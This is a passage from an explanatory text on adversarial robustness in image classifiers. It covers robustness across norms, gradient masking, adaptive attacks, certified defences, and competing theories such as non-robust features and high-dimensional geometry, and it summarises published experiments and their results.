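Adversarial training protects a network mainly against the perturbations used in training. Weighted sums show why. An L-infinity budget of ε can shift the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, while an L2 budget of ε can shift it by ε times the square root of the sum of their squares. In the earlier cat-versus-truck program, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 could turn a cat's score of +1 negative. An L2 budget of 0.5 can lower that score by only 0.55, so it stays positive.

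A classifier can resist attacks under one norm and still fail under another. Another simple program multiplies one pixel value by ten, subtracts four and ignores the rest of the picture. If that value is 0.5, the score is again +1. The standard L-infinity budget allows a change of eight steps out of 255, which lowers the score by at most 0.31, so the program withstands every attack within that budget. An L2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can apply the whole change to that one value and lower the score to −4.

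Perturbations of the kind used in training can also defeat the defence if they are larger. When Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at other budgets, accuracy held up or improved at smaller ones. For the network trained on handwritten digits, it dropped sharply soon after the budget passed the training value of 0.3. The same network kept quite good accuracy against L2 perturbations with a length of up to 4.5, so protection can carry over to a new norm to some extent.

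*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench under L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, where the L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. It argues that a score for a single norm hides worst-case failures that attacks under other norms expose. The network's design also matters. In 2023 work on ImageNet, Singh, Croce and Hein replaced the layer that cuts a picture into patches with a short stack of convolutions, which are filters that slide across the picture. Networks with this change, trained only against L-infinity attacks, held up better against L1 and L2 attacks.

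### How defences came to look stronger than they were

Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier study that reported 70% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.7. That can't be the network's true robust accuracy, because an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. The study tested its network only with the fast gradient sign method, which didn't produce the grey picture.

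Many later defences passed their tests because of a subtler problem, gradient masking. The gradient at the original picture stops pointing towards nearby adversarial examples, although they still exist. Gradient masking made the neural networks in the early PDF experiment look robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference that year. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design.

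The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the three ways defences can obscure the gradient. Some defences shatter it with a step that has no usable slope, such as rounding pixel values. Others alter the picture at random before classifying it, so the gradient differs each time it is computed. A third group passes the picture through a network many times, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

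An attacker who knows the defence can usually work around the masking. The attacker can get past rounding by computing the gradient as if the rounding step were smooth, and past random alterations by averaging the gradient over many random draws to recover a useful direction. An attack designed against a particular defence is called an adaptive attack, and a defence's reported robust accuracy isn't reliable until the defence has been tested against one.

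In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks meant to make careless testing harder. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. A third, FAB, looks for a nearby point on the other side of the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the picture and uses only the network's outputs, so a misleading gradient can't affect it. All settings are fixed in advance, so people can't weaken the test of their own defence by choosing bad settings.

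AutoAttack also doesn't adapt to unusual defences, because its settings are fixed, and RobustBench has had to lower some of its scores. A 2020 defence with a new kind of activation function scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% once testers restarted Square Attack 30 times. Another, from 2021, dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers used adversarial examples made for the network it was built on. A 2024 modification of the current record holder seemed to raise its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack that replaced the added component with a smooth approximation lowered it to 73.10%.

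*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a defence in which the network receives a stack of noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions. Small additional classifiers each read an answer from a different intermediate layer, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car may leave the earlier layers' answers unchanged. A voting rule rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then combines them by taking, for instance, each class's third-highest score across the layers instead of the average. An attacker therefore gains little by fooling one layer very badly.

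Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, and about 78% and 51% with some. These results would have been close to or above the records. They were also confident because, when they started from a blank image and searched for one the network would assign to a given class, the result looked like that class to a person. The same search on ordinary networks produces only noise.

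In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and attacked it. They found that the loss around a picture was so jagged that gradient steps mostly made no progress. They also tested the strength of the original evaluation by rebuilding the last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack should then have succeeded every time, but it succeeded only 60% of the time.

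Zhang and colleagues then improved the attack step by step, on 100 test pictures from each dataset:

| Attack within 8/255 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 rounds | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, made on a version that averages the layers' scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
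| The same, with more computation and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result of two separate attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from searching for adversarial examples with the voting rule removed, then testing them against the full defence. So the rule had mainly made adversarial examples harder to find. None of the techniques was new. With 100 pictures, the final figures could be off by several points, but not by enough to support the original claims.

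The re-evaluation itself had to be corrected after its first version reported a robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output rather than from the original picture. The perturbations could therefore grow to 160/255, large enough to obscure the picture with noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the table above comes from their corrected version.

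Fort, who invented the defence, maintains that it keeps some real robustness. In his own preliminary test of a stronger version with a correctly bounded attack, he measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100, less than half of the 48% originally claimed. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the versions with added adversarial training, whose trained networks and training code aren't public. Their work therefore doesn't independently check the claims of 78% and 51% for those versions.

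Fort also noticed that some successful attacks changed what people saw, even within the standard budget. He showed a lecture audience an attacked picture of a house that the network classified as a road, and one of the sea that it classified as a mountain. Choosing from a short list of classes, the audience agreed with the network. Fort had selected these two pictures, but the result is consistent with the more systematic count of invalid pictures by Bartoldson and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues found recognisable shapes in only some of their own perturbations, and conclude that perturbations people can interpret are not a reliable sign of a robust network.

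In their judgment, every empirical defence of this general type has failed except those based on adversarial training. Adversarial training has held up well. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy under PGD in 2017, and RobustBench now lists their method at 44.04% under AutoAttack, less than two points lower, even though attackers have had years and good reason to improve.

### Guarantees that don't depend on an attack

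A robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound. Certified robustness provides a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer. One method calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take when every pixel varies within its limits. If the correct class scores highest in every case, the image is certified. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so the method works best on networks trained to keep the ranges narrow. RobustBench lists one such network, a small one from 2020, with 32.24% provable robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 32.64%, so the true value is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

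Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed into a practical method, works with networks of any design. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each pixel value of each copy, and takes a vote among the network's answers. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the leading class wins with probability at least p_A and every other class has probability at most p_B, no perturbation with an L2 length below R can change the result of the vote, where

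R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The two-class case also shows where the formula comes from. An attacker who shifts the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Suppose the network answers "cat" on 99% of the copies. The attacker can change the vote with the shortest shift if the decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift, with 99% of the cloud on the cat side. On a bell curve, this boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. Until the shift is that long, more than half of the cloud stays on the cat side and "cat" wins the vote. With σ at 0.25, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

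The guarantee holds only with high probability, because nobody can test every possible noisy copy. Even if all of 1,000 copies come out as "cat", one can say with 99.9% confidence only that the true share is at least 99.3%, which limits the radius to about 0.62 at the same σ. More noise would give a larger radius for the same share of votes, but it would also make the pictures harder for the network to recognise. A σ of 0.25 already moves a typical pixel value by dozens of steps out of 255. Each answer also takes as much computation as 1,000 ordinary ones.

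An L2 radius of 0.58 is also small compared with the standard L-infinity budget, which lets an attacker change every value by up to eight steps. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by eight steps gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74. The certificate covers a uniform change of at most two steps.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, and later smoothed classifiers have scored higher. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, would change each value by about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

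## The explanation from non-robust features

The linear account does not explain why training so often gives the correct answer such a small lead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the reason in the data and argued that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the correct label. Training picks these patterns up because they improve accuracy, and an attacker can reverse them with changes too small for people to notice.

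### One strong clue and 900 weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had already worked out a toy case of this kind in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). A classifier has to tell apart two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input contains one strong clue, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and many weak clues, say 900. Each weak clue is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1.

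The sign of a single weak clue matches the label only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 is far more reliable, because most of the noise cancels out. Its mean is still 0.1y, but its standard deviation is 1/√900, or about 0.033. Zero is therefore three standard deviations from the mean, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is almost five percentage points more accurate than one that uses the strong clue.

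Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 0.2, which is a fifth of a weak clue's standard deviation. If the attacker shifts all the weak clues by 0.2 towards the wrong class, the mean of their average moves from 0.1y to −0.1y, and the accuracy of the classifier that uses the average drops from 99.87% to 0.13%. The strong clue is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 can't reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only this clue keeps its 95% accuracy.

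The most accurate classifier possible uses all 901 clues, including the strong one, and gets 99.95% of ordinary inputs right. But the weak clues together typically outweigh the strong one by about six to one, so the same attack still pushes the classifier's accuracy below 1%.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every highly accurate classifier has this weakness in this setting. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong clue is wrong and the weak clues point the other way. A classifier with 99% accuracy can get at most a fifth of these inputs wrong, so it must follow the weak clues in at least four-fifths of them. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look just like these, except that the strong clue is right. The classifier still follows the weak clues at least four-fifths of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. For a classifier with 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. More training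 data can't raise these limits, because the conflict between the clues is in the distribution itself.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues generalised this into a set of definitions. A feature f is any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They rescale each feature so that it has an average of zero and a variance of one over the data. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, they then distinguish three properties:

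- A feature is ρ-useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, where ρ is greater than zero. On average, the feature's value agrees with the label.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if E[min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where γ is greater than zero. The feature still agrees with the label on average after the worst permitted perturbation of each picture.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but its worst-case average is negative.

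In the toy case, the strong clue has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls to 0.70 under attack. The rescaled average of the weak clues has a usefulness of 0.95, which falls to −0.95 under attack. Ordinary training favors useful features whether or not they are robust. Adversarial training also takes robustness into account, because a feature that an attacker can reverse raises the loss on perturbed pictures.

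### Why robustness can cost accuracy

This would explain why robust networks lose clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on larger training sets but improved it when they trained on few pictures, most clearly on handwritten digits. With little data, the perturbed pictures probably work like extra examples, whereas a network with plenty of data can learn many weak patterns reliably, so ignoring them lowers its accuracy more.

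Tsipras and colleagues also tested the idea on handwritten digits with linear classifiers. An ordinarily trained classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label. When they kept only the pixels with a fairly strong correlation, ordinary training produced a robust classifier. Adding weaker pixels back raised its accuracy but reduced its robustness.

Other evidence comes from comparing networks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) measured the size of the perturbation needed to fool each of 18 ImageNet networks and found that smaller perturbations tended to fool the more accurate networks. According to its fitted curve for the L-infinity norm, fooling a network with 80% accuracy takes a perturbation about a third as large as fooling a network with 60% accuracy. The networks also differ in design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy.

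This doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable for photographs. It is unavoidable in the toy case because the strong clue is wrong 5% of the time and nothing else is robust. Ilyas and colleagues describe a different case where the two classes can be separated perfectly. Ordinary training still relies on a fragile feature there, but adversarial training finds a boundary that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Human robustness doesn't prove that such a boundary exists for real pictures, because people are less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks, as Tsipras and colleagues point out.

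### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Definitions and toy cases can't show that real photographs contain useful non-robust features. For that, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which, as far as people can see, most of the labels are wrong:

1. Train a network on the original pictures in the ordinary way.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class. Either choose it at random, or always take the next class in the list, so that every cat gets the same target.
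3. Run 100 rounds of targeted PGD on the picture, within an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Store the perturbed picture with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels only, and test it on the normal test set with the correct labels.

The new network might see a picture that is plainly a dog with the label "cat". If the perturbation were only a flaw in the first network, it would contain nothing that helps to recognise real cats, and the new network should fail. It did much better than that. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, and an L2 budget of 3:

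| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on normal restricted ImageNet test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on restricted ImageNet.

The fixed-target experiment is stricter, even though its scores are lower. With random targets, what people see in a picture is unrelated to its new label, so learning it doesn't help the network. With fixed targets, the visible content perfectly predicts the new label in training, but this association gives wrong answers on the test set. A network that relied on visible content would label cats as the next class and score close to 0%. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

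Ilyas and colleagues confirmed this by testing the network with shifted labels, which counted an answer as correct if it named the class after the true one. The network scored only 16.2%. They then repeated the construction, using in step 1 an adversarially trained network, whose answers seldom change under small perturbations. The new network scored 5.8% with the true labels and 65.5% with the shifted ones. So networks do learn the misleading visible content when the perturbations contain no better signal for predicting the labels.

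*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the random-target version of the experiment on five medical image collections and reports useful non-robust features there too. To a radiologist, the training pictures would look unchanged but mislabelled.

### Other ways to learn from wrong labels

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a problem with random targets. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. Random relabelling at first removes the feature's correlation with the labels. But the attack then raises the feature slightly in pictures with the new label "cat" and lowers it slightly in those with the new label "dog". A network could learn from this small difference that a high value means "cat". That rule is also correct on normal pictures, so the network's success on them would come from a robust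 feature.

To measure this leakage, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier, one for each CIFAR-10 class, and trained a new linear classifier on those alone. With the random-target pictures, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the normal test set. More complicated robust features might leak more, so 23.5% is a lower bound on the leakage. With the fixed-target pictures, it reached 6.81%, worse than guessing. The 63.3% result therefore overstates what non-robust features can do by themselves, and the medical results may too, but the objection does not undermine the 43.7% result.

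Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also found a gap in the definitions. Suppose a feature is the sum of a robust part that predicts the label and a fragile part that predicts nothing. If the fragile part is easy enough to change, the sum counts as useful and non-robust, although everything useful in it is robust. In the fixed-target experiment, however, an attack on such a feature would change only the fragile part. The new network would then connect the robust part with the wrong class and fail the test. The network in the experiment succeeded, so the perturbations must have reversed something that was itself predictive.

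Another objection is that the labels alone could carry the information. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He used it to label all 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with their wrong labels. A new network trained on these unperturbed pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the standard test set. In another experiment, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to assign digit labels to pictures of clothes. A second network, trained only on the clothing pictures with those labels, classified real digits with 91.04% accuracy.

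Wallace concluded that a trained network leaks information into the labels it produces, and that the experiment with perturbed pictures is a special case of this. He is right that a network can learn from wrong labels without adversarial perturbations. But his result also depends on useful features. If a half-trained network labels a horse on green grass as a frog, the next network learns from that picture to associate green with frogs, which is often correct. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, call this feature distillation and say it is exactly their hypothesis. In the fixed-target experiment, the new network could learn something correct only from the perturbations, which had an L2 length of at most 0.5.

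### Why different networks make the same mistakes

The theory gives a simple explanation of transfer. If the fragile patterns are in the data, two networks trained on similar data will tend to learn the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses such a pattern will mislead both. This fits the early finding that adversarial digits transferred between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that other networks often give an adversarial example the same wrong label, which the theory would also explain.

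Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation with five network designs. They trained a network of each design on fixed-target pictures made with a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, and measured its accuracy on normal test pictures. They also measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. The designs that learned the most from the fixed-target pictures were also fooled most often. With only five designs, the result is suggestive rather than conclusive, but it is what one would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

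If shared features cause transfer, adversarial examples that don't transfer should teach a new network nothing. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built such examples. His attack searches for a perturbation that makes one network choose the target class while ten other networks, trained from different random starts, keep giving the correct answer. Each step combines the gradient that lowers the first network's loss for the target with the average gradient that lowers the other networks' loss for the true class. The attack succeeded on about 99% of pictures, nearly as often as ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of perturbation:

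| Attack used to make the training pictures | Transfer to a new network | New network's accuracy, true labels | New network's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 budget 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's examples learned the visible content and almost nothing that helped predict the true labels. So a network also has vulnerabilities that come from its particular parameters and don't correspond to any useful pattern in the data. Nakkiran concluded that standard PGD finds features, but that these bugs are abundant too.

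Nakkiran also constructed a case in which adversarial examples come only from bugs. The pictures are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. He trained an 18-layer network until it had memorised almost all of its 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on nearly every test picture, although a simple classifier could tell black from white under perturbations 90 times as large. The network was still robust after one pass through the data. It became fragile later, by bending its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels.

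Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never claimed that every adversarial example comes from a feature. They claim that repairing the bugs wouldn't be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also correctly count Nakkiran's failed transfer as support for their account of transfer. Their claim that networks prefer the non-robust patterns to the misleading visible ones is less well supported. In their own experiment, the scores were 43.7% for the non-robust patterns and 16.2% for the visible ones, but in Nakkiran's L-infinity version with ordinary PGD, they were 23.7% and 40.4%. The preference evidently depends on how the attack is set up.

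### How many adversarial examples use features

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the results of the original experiments and then tried to sort adversarial examples into the two kinds to find out how common each is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starts. They measured how much the average output of these four changed between the original picture and the perturbed one, and divided that change by the usual difference in output between normal pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation affects the other networks about as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means that it barely affects them, so the attack exploits a flaw specific to one network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

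On CIFAR-10, many of the successful attacks with very small budgets exploited bugs, while most of those with larger budgets changed features. Reaching the nearest bug apparently takes a smaller perturbation than reversing a predictive feature, but once the budget allows both, the gradient mostly leads to features. Adversarially trained networks resisted attacks that exploit bugs particularly well, and attacks on them needed a budget of about 32/255, four times the standard one, to change features reliably.

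Bugs were also much more fragile. Crawford and colleagues took targeted examples with a budget of 16/255 and applied the small random changes used in training, such as flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong target label 95.1% of the time, compared with only 3.9% for examples made not to transfer. For those examples, the network returned to the correct answer in 85.7% of cases.

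The score measures transfer and is based on the assumption that transfer reveals features, so it can't be independent evidence for that assumption. The test with flips and crops is better evidence because it uses only the network under attack. Crawford and colleagues also think the two kinds of examples lie on a continuum, with many in between.

### Rebuilding pictures from robust features

If non-robust features cause most of the trouble, removing them from the training pictures should make ordinary training produce robust networks. Ilyas and colleagues attempted this with a second construction:

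1. Adversarially train a network, and let g(x) be the list of numbers in its last layer before the classification.
2. For each training picture x, pick another training picture at random as a starting point.
3. Change the starting picture's pixels by gradient descent until its list of numbers is as close as possible to g(x).
4. Store the result with the label of x.
5. Train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way.

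The starting picture is random, so whatever remains of it should have no connection with the label. Only the features that the robust network uses should still predict the class. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues did the same with the features of an ordinary network. They tested all the networks on normal CIFAR-10 pictures under L2 attacks:

| Training method and pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
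|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.00% |

Changing only the pictures raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.49% to 48.20%, so the training data do affect robustness. But at the larger budget, training on the rebuilt pictures gave less than a third of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. In later tests at the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255, Crawford and colleagues measured 2.0% robust accuracy for a network trained on rebuilt pictures, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They found that the rebuilt pictures still contained non-robust features, which explains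 the gap but also means that the method did not fully isolate the robust features.

### What kind of pattern people are missing

A non-robust feature could be an accident of how a dataset was assembled, such as a faint trace left by the cameras that took the cat pictures. It could also be a small piece of something people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features are of this second kind, which they describe as entangled with robust features.

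They trained networks on mislabelled perturbed images, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and tested them on images rebuilt from the features of robust networks. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, a network that had learned only non-robust ones should do no better than guessing on this test. With random targets, their CIFAR-10 networks scored 21.4 to 23.4%, depending on how robust the network behind the rebuilt images was. With fixed targets, which rule out leakage, they scored 11.1 to 14.3%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The fixed-target result was clearer on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where networks scored 21.8 to 24.4%, compared with about 11% for guessing.

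This supports some entanglement, though less firmly than it first seems. The test requires pictures in which only robust features are useful, and Crawford and colleagues later found non-robust features in pictures made by the same method. Those features could account for some of the networks' modest success.

A second result from Springer and colleagues doesn't depend on this assumption. They made targeted adversarial examples on one network and tested them on networks with different architectures. Examples made on an ordinary network mostly failed to produce the target label on the other networks. Examples made on a very slightly robust network, adversarially trained with an L2 budget of about 1/16, worked far more often. So the patterns that networks share most widely may not be the most fragile ones. This refines the account of transfer, since a pattern has to be weak enough for the attacker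 to change but robust enough for many networks to learn.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything except predicting labels. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures from the features of ordinary or robust classifiers, then trained networks on the rebuilt pictures in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used no labels: contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove noise. Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from normal pictures.

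The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for pictures containing robust features and 0.307 for pictures containing non-robust features, although the non-robust pictures worked well for training with labels. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of training and don't capture what is in a picture.

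That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Ilyas and colleagues defined a feature as useful if it correlates with the label, and Li and colleagues' results don't rule out that correlation. A faint pattern can predict a label very well and still contribute almost nothing to filling in a missing patch, because it makes up so little of the picture. But the results do limit how much a network could be learning from such a pattern. Knowing what a cat looks like helps a person with many tasks, including drawing a cat or noticing that part of one is hidden, while a non-robust feature seems to help with little besides naming the class.

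The theory also fits a more general explanation of why networks fail on data unlike their training data. A network relies on superficial statistics that correlate with the label, and its accuracy falls when fog, a new camera or an attacker breaks the correlation. On this view, an adversarial example is a worst-case change in the data, and protecting a network against tiny perturbations may only lead it to rely on other superficial statistics. Adversarial training can make networks less accurate on foggy pictures. Engstrom and colleagues agree that networks should withstand a much broader range of changes. They also welcome the finding that networks can classify pictures using only the finest detail, which people hardly notice, as another example of useful information that looks meaningless to humans.

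### A real regularity that people don't use

If the theory of non-robust features is right, Goodfellow and colleagues' comparison with a Potemkin village is too harsh for many adversarial examples. When a network classifies a perturbed picture of a cat as a truck, it may have correctly detected a pattern that usually goes with trucks. The pattern also holds beyond the training pictures. The networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on mislabelled pictures scored 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set whose pictures differ somewhat from the original ones.

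Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. The classifier was trained to produce correct labels, and the faint patterns helped it do so. People assume that a tiny change to the pixels shouldn't matter, but ordinary training doesn't include this requirement. An explanation of a network's answer in terms of ears and whiskers may therefore leave out much of what the network used.

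But a pattern can hold across photographs of trucks without being a fact about trucks. In the toy case, the 900 weak clues are excellent evidence of the class as long as nobody tampers with them, and misleading once somebody does. The classifier has learned the correlation correctly, but it hasn't learned that the correlation depends on how the inputs were produced. It couldn't learn that from ordinary training data, which contain no tampered inputs.

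## Explanations from geometry, limited data and crowded representations

According to the theory of non-robust features, adversarial examples arise from patterns in photographs. But they also occur in artificial data that contain no such patterns, so some researchers look for the cause in the geometry of high-dimensional space, in a shortage of training data or parameters, or in how networks represent what they learn. These accounts differ on whether better training could remove the weakness.

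### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *Adversarial Spheres*, later retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a very simple classification task. Each input is a list of 500 numbers representing a point on one of two spheres with the same centre. The inner sphere has a radius of 1 and the outer one a radius of 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. A program can do this without error by computing the point's distance from the centre.

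They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. Next they ran a version of PGD that moves a point only along its own sphere, so its correct class can't change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, this search found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors were too rare for random sampling to find, yet almost every point had one nearby. These inputs lie on the same sphere as the training points, so the errors can't be blamed on a changed class or on inputs unlike the training data.

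A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, given by

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the z's are the input's coordinates after a rotation and the α's are numbers that training sets. The network answers "inner" if the sum is below 1. It is perfect if every α lies between 0.59 (1 divided by 1.3²) and 1. After training on a million points, it too made no errors on 10 million points from each sphere, although well over half of its 500 α's were outside that range. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the α's that are too high and those that are too low average out. An attacker moves the point towards an axis where the α is wrong.

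When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on 50 million points instead of one million, all 500 α's were right and it had no adversarial examples. That is a lot of data for such a simple rule. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* remarks that a person wouldn't need a million points to notice that every list has one of two lengths. Ordinary training also doesn't particularly favour the perfect solution. When the network started from a perfect setting in another run, further training lowered its average loss, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again.

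Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error, which holds for every classifier of the spheres. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, this distance is greatest when the errors form a single round cap. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever point is taken as the pole, so even a cap that covers 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator. In D dimensions, the average distance is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√D, which is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions. To double that distance, the classifier would have to cut its error rate to about one in 600,000. Sixty trained networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, all came close to the limit, so on this task a network can become much more robust only by making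 far fewer errors.

High dimension makes it easy for a classifier to have errors close to its inputs, but for handwritten digits it doesn't make them unavoidable. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had its errors at an average distance of 1.3. Digits vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a classifier's errors could in principle be much further away than they are.

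### Errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied a similar argument to photographs by counting a network's errors on noisy copies of a picture. Suppose that noise with standard deviation σ makes the network misclassify a share μ of the copies. If the decision boundary near the picture is flat, its L2 distance from the picture is σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), the same relation that randomized smoothing uses. With σ at 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.23 away. The noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture are typically 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. So even a low error rate under heavy noise implies that there is an adversarial example very close to the picture.

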